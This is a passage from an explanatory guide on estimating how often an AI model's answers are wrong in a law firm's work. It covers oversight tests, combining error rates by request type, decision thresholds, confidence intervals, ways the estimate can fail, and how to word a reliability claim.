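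Even a correct conditional forecast may not be enough for the client to decide what to do. Clients who refuse early offers might win more often than others only because people with strong cases are more likely to refuse, in which case refusing wouldn't improve anyone's chances. To study whether AI can predict the effect of a decision, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. They may learn something about causal forecasting in general, but court cases differ from strategy games in many ways that could matter.

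### Work that an expert can mark but the reviewer can't

Another kind of bridging test measures whether the people who review a model's work can find its mistakes:

1. Choose tasks that a specialist can mark reliably but a typical reviewer can't.
2. Have the model do the tasks.
3. Let the reviewers judge the results with whatever help they would normally have, such as web search or another model.
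4. Have the specialist mark the same results separately, and count the bad ones that the reviewers accepted.

In what researchers call sandwiching, a non-expert supervises a model whose ability lies between the non-expert's and an expert's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that researchers can test a way of helping the non-expert by comparing the results with those under expert supervision. For example, a firm could have trainees review memos about patent disputes and then have a patent specialist mark the same memos. If the specialist finds 20 bad memos and the trainees accepted 12 of them, the trainees caught only 40% of the bad memos.

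Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments of this kind with GPT-4. In one, people without special knowledge read the model's long answers to questions whose correct answers the researchers knew, then did research online. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Some also received research guidance from GPT-4, but it gave no overall advantage. In the other experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

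GPT-4 is obsolete, but it was the people checking its answers who tended to become more confident in wrong ones, so the problem may well persist with newer models. If a trainee spends an hour checking a memo online and becomes more confident in it, the firm shouldn't take that as strong evidence that the memo is right.

Sandwiching's main flaw is that it works only where the specialist's marks are reliable. A firm that applies the result to questions that specialists disagree on, or share a mistake about, has to assume that reviewers do about as well on those questions, though they could easily do worse.

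### Checkable claims inside open-ended answers

A tester can also build some right answers into an open-ended question:

1. Write the question from a source that contains definite findings.
2. List the claims a good answer must make, with the passage that supports each one.
3. Add a tempting mistake that a good answer must avoid.
4. Have experts correct the list, then check each answer against it.

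Dorm and Vesterbacka built their 179 medical questions in roughly this way. A language model wrote each question from a paper without seeing the results, so that the wording wouldn't give the results away. If a model with no sources could make at least half of the required claims, the question went to the experts with a warning, because a model could answer it from memory. The experts reviewed 180 questions, dropped one, and left 125 unchanged.

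In the question about frailty and stroke risk, the tempting mistake is to adjust a patient's blood-thinning drugs according to frailty. The paper found an association between frailty and stroke but didn't test that treatment. For a settlement memo, the required claims could include the filing deadline and the cap on damages, and the mistake could be telling the client to wait past the deadline for a better offer.

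The main flaw is that a memo can make every required claim and still give bad advice. Dorm and Vesterbacka's test scored each answer only on the required claims it stated or contradicted, so an answer could state them all, make the tempting mistake, and still get full marks. Counting such mistakes separately would fix that, but a tester can list only the mistakes that someone has thought of.

### Combining the error rates

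A firm that has measured several kinds of question separately still needs an error rate for the mixture it actually uses the model for. To get one, multiply each type's share of requests by its error rate and add the results:

expected error = (share 1 × error 1) + (share 2 × error 2) + … + an interval for the types nobody has measured

The error rate on an unmeasured type of question could be anything from 0% to 100%, so that type adds between zero and its full share of all questions to the overall error rate. The table shows the calculation for an invented firm.

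| Type of request | Share of requests | Error rate | Contribution to total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Applying settled rules to a case | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| Contested judgment | 20% | Not measured | 0 to 20 points |
| All requests | 100% | | 8.5% to 28.5% |

Leaving out contested judgment and averaging the other two types gives 10.6%. Using that figure for all requests assumes that the model is also wrong on 10.6% of contested judgments, and there is no evidence for that.

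The firm could instead assume that the model is at least as likely to make mistakes on contested judgments as on applying settled rules. That would raise the lower end of the interval to 12.5%. The assumption is plausible, but guesses about which tasks are hard for models are sometimes wrong. In *InclusionMed*, for example, the top models scored higher on communicating with patients than on medical calculation.

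All the rates must use the same unit, here errors per request. To use a rate per claim, the firm must first adjust for the number of claims in each answer.

### When acting on an answer pays

The confidence threshold for guessing on a test with penalties also applies to acting on a model's answer. If acting on a right answer gains *G* and acting on a wrong one loses *L*, acting pays on average only when the probability *p* of being right meets this condition:

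*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If the loss is nine times the gain, *p* must be above 90%, so the error rate must be below 10%. The firm's overall rate is between 8.5% and 28.5%, so the firm can't tell from the measured types whether acting on every answer would be worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the model were wrong on fewer than 7.5% of contested judgments, because these errors must add less than 1.5 percentage points to keep the overall rate below 10%.

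The firm doesn't have to treat every type of request the same way, however. Suppose it gets 100 requests, gains 1 from each right answer it acts on, and loses 9 from each wrong one:

| | Right | Wrong | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 47.5 | 2.5 | +25 |
| Applying settled rules | 24 | 6 | −30 |
| Contested judgment | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | −180 to +20 |

If the firm acts on all of the model's answers, it gains at most 15, even if the model never errs on a contested judgment. If it acts only on the look-ups, it gains 25. So it shouldn't act on the model's application of rules without checking it. It should act on the contested judgments as well only if the model's error rate on them is below 10%.

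This calculation assumes that lawyers can tell the types apart and that a mistake costs the same in each. A wrong settlement recommendation may cost far more than a wrong year, so contested judgments would require a lower error rate. The calculation also treats not acting as worth zero. If the alternative is to pay a lawyer who also makes mistakes, the firm should compare the model with that lawyer.

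### Narrowing the interval

The firm could use a bridging test to estimate the model's error rate on contested judgments. Suppose it finds 200 disputed points of law that appeal courts decided after the model's training data ended. It gives the model the documents from before each ruling, turns off web search so it can't look up the answer, and asks which side should win. The model disagrees with the court on 30 points, an error rate of 15%.

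Khaitan and colleagues report a Wilson interval, a standard way to show how uncertain a percentage is when it is estimated from a limited sample. Here, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. Because contested judgments make up a fifth of requests, they would add between 2.1 and 4.1 points to the total error rate. If the other two error rates were exact, the total would be between 10.6% and 12.6%. The test would have narrowed the interval from 20 points to 2 and put all of it above the 10% limit.

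In practice, the other two rates would be uncertain too. If the 5% came from 500 look-ups and the 20% from 100 applications of rules, the interval for the overall error rate would run from about 9% to 14%, which includes 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 applications of rules, so the firm would learn more about the overall rate by testing more of those than by finding more disputed points of law.

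The test also covers only some kinds of contested judgment. An appeal court's ruling settles a point of law but doesn't show how a jury would react to a witness or whether a client should have accepted an offer. Suppose disputed points of law make up 12% of requests and other contested judgments 8%. If the firm applies the test result only to the 12% and treats the two original rates as exact, the total is between 9.8% and 19.0%.

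Even a perfect score on a very small test would help little. With no errors in 40 questions, the 95% interval for the error rate extends to 8.8%, above the 7.5% limit for acting on every answer. The model would need to answer at least 48 questions without an error to bring the upper end below that limit.

### How the estimate can fail

A model may make more errors on the same type of question in actual use than in the test. It might easily find a date in a two-page statute but miss the same date in a 400-page case file. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' answers on clean and buried evidence. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was close to its accuracy with clean evidence, but it was mildly overconfident with buried evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. If the invented firm's error rate for look-ups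 rose from 5% to 15% in messy files, its total error rate would rise by five points.

A type of question can also be too broad. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models without search on 3,000 prediction-market questions. Claude Opus 4.1's Brier score on recent events was 0.123 for weather and 0.205 for sports, while the overall scores of the four Claude models were within 0.009 of one another. Some topics may have more predictable outcomes, but someone who relied on the average score would still misjudge the model's error on both. The direction of the error can also change. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models make forecasts too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions but overestimate the size of effects in social science experiments.

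After a few months of good look-ups, lawyers may also start to trust the model with harder questions. If the shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 40% and 30%, the original interval becomes 9.5% to 39.5%, even though the model is no worse. Lawyers may also leave out facts that the test questions included, as people did in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. The firm can reduce both problems by drawing its test questions from recent requests, worded as the lawyers wrote them, and by recalculating the shares every few months.

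Finally, the model or its tools may change. A newer version can be worse at some tasks. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1 at forecasting without search. Changing the search tool can matter more than changing the model. In *ForecastGym*, switching search services changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models were 0.027 apart. A firm could keep some questions private and rerun them after each update, although it would need many questions to detect a small change.

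### How to word a reliability claim

"The model is 90% accurate on legal work" is a poor reliability claim because it leaves out which model was tested, what kind of legal work it did, who marked the answers and how many there were. Khaitan and colleagues report their result much more usefully, giving the number of problems solved, the number attempted, a confidence interval and their reasons for excluding 13 problems. They also give the result without exclusions, 13 solved out of 100, so readers can see how much difference the exclusions made.

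The invented firm could write a statement like this:

> In November 2026, the firm tested Model X (version 4.1) on three types of question. The model used the firm's legal database to look up facts and apply settled rules, but had no search for disputed points of law. The questions were a random sample of lawyers' requests from September and October, except for the disputed points, which came from appeals decided after the model's training data ended. Two partners who did not choose the model checked the answers against statutes and rulings. They marked an answer wrong if its conclusion was wrong or it cited a source that did not support it. The model answered every question. It got 25 of 500 look-ups wrong (5%, 95% interval 3.4% to 7.3%), 20 of 100 applications of settled rules (20%, 13.3% to 28.9%) and 30 of 200 disputed points (15%, 10.7% to 20.6%). These types make up 50%, 30% and 12%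 of requests. The other 8% are judgments, such as whether to accept a settlement offer. The firm did not measure errors on these and makes no claim about them. Allowing for any error rate on that 8%, and for the limited samples, the firm estimates that between about 8% and 21% of all answers are wrong. This estimate assumes that lawyers keep asking the same mix of questions, that future questions are about as hard, and that the appeals resemble the disputed points in the firm's own cases. It does not apply if the supplier changes the model or the firm changes the database. Lawyers may act on a look-up without checking it if a wrong answer would do no more than nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. They must check all other answers.
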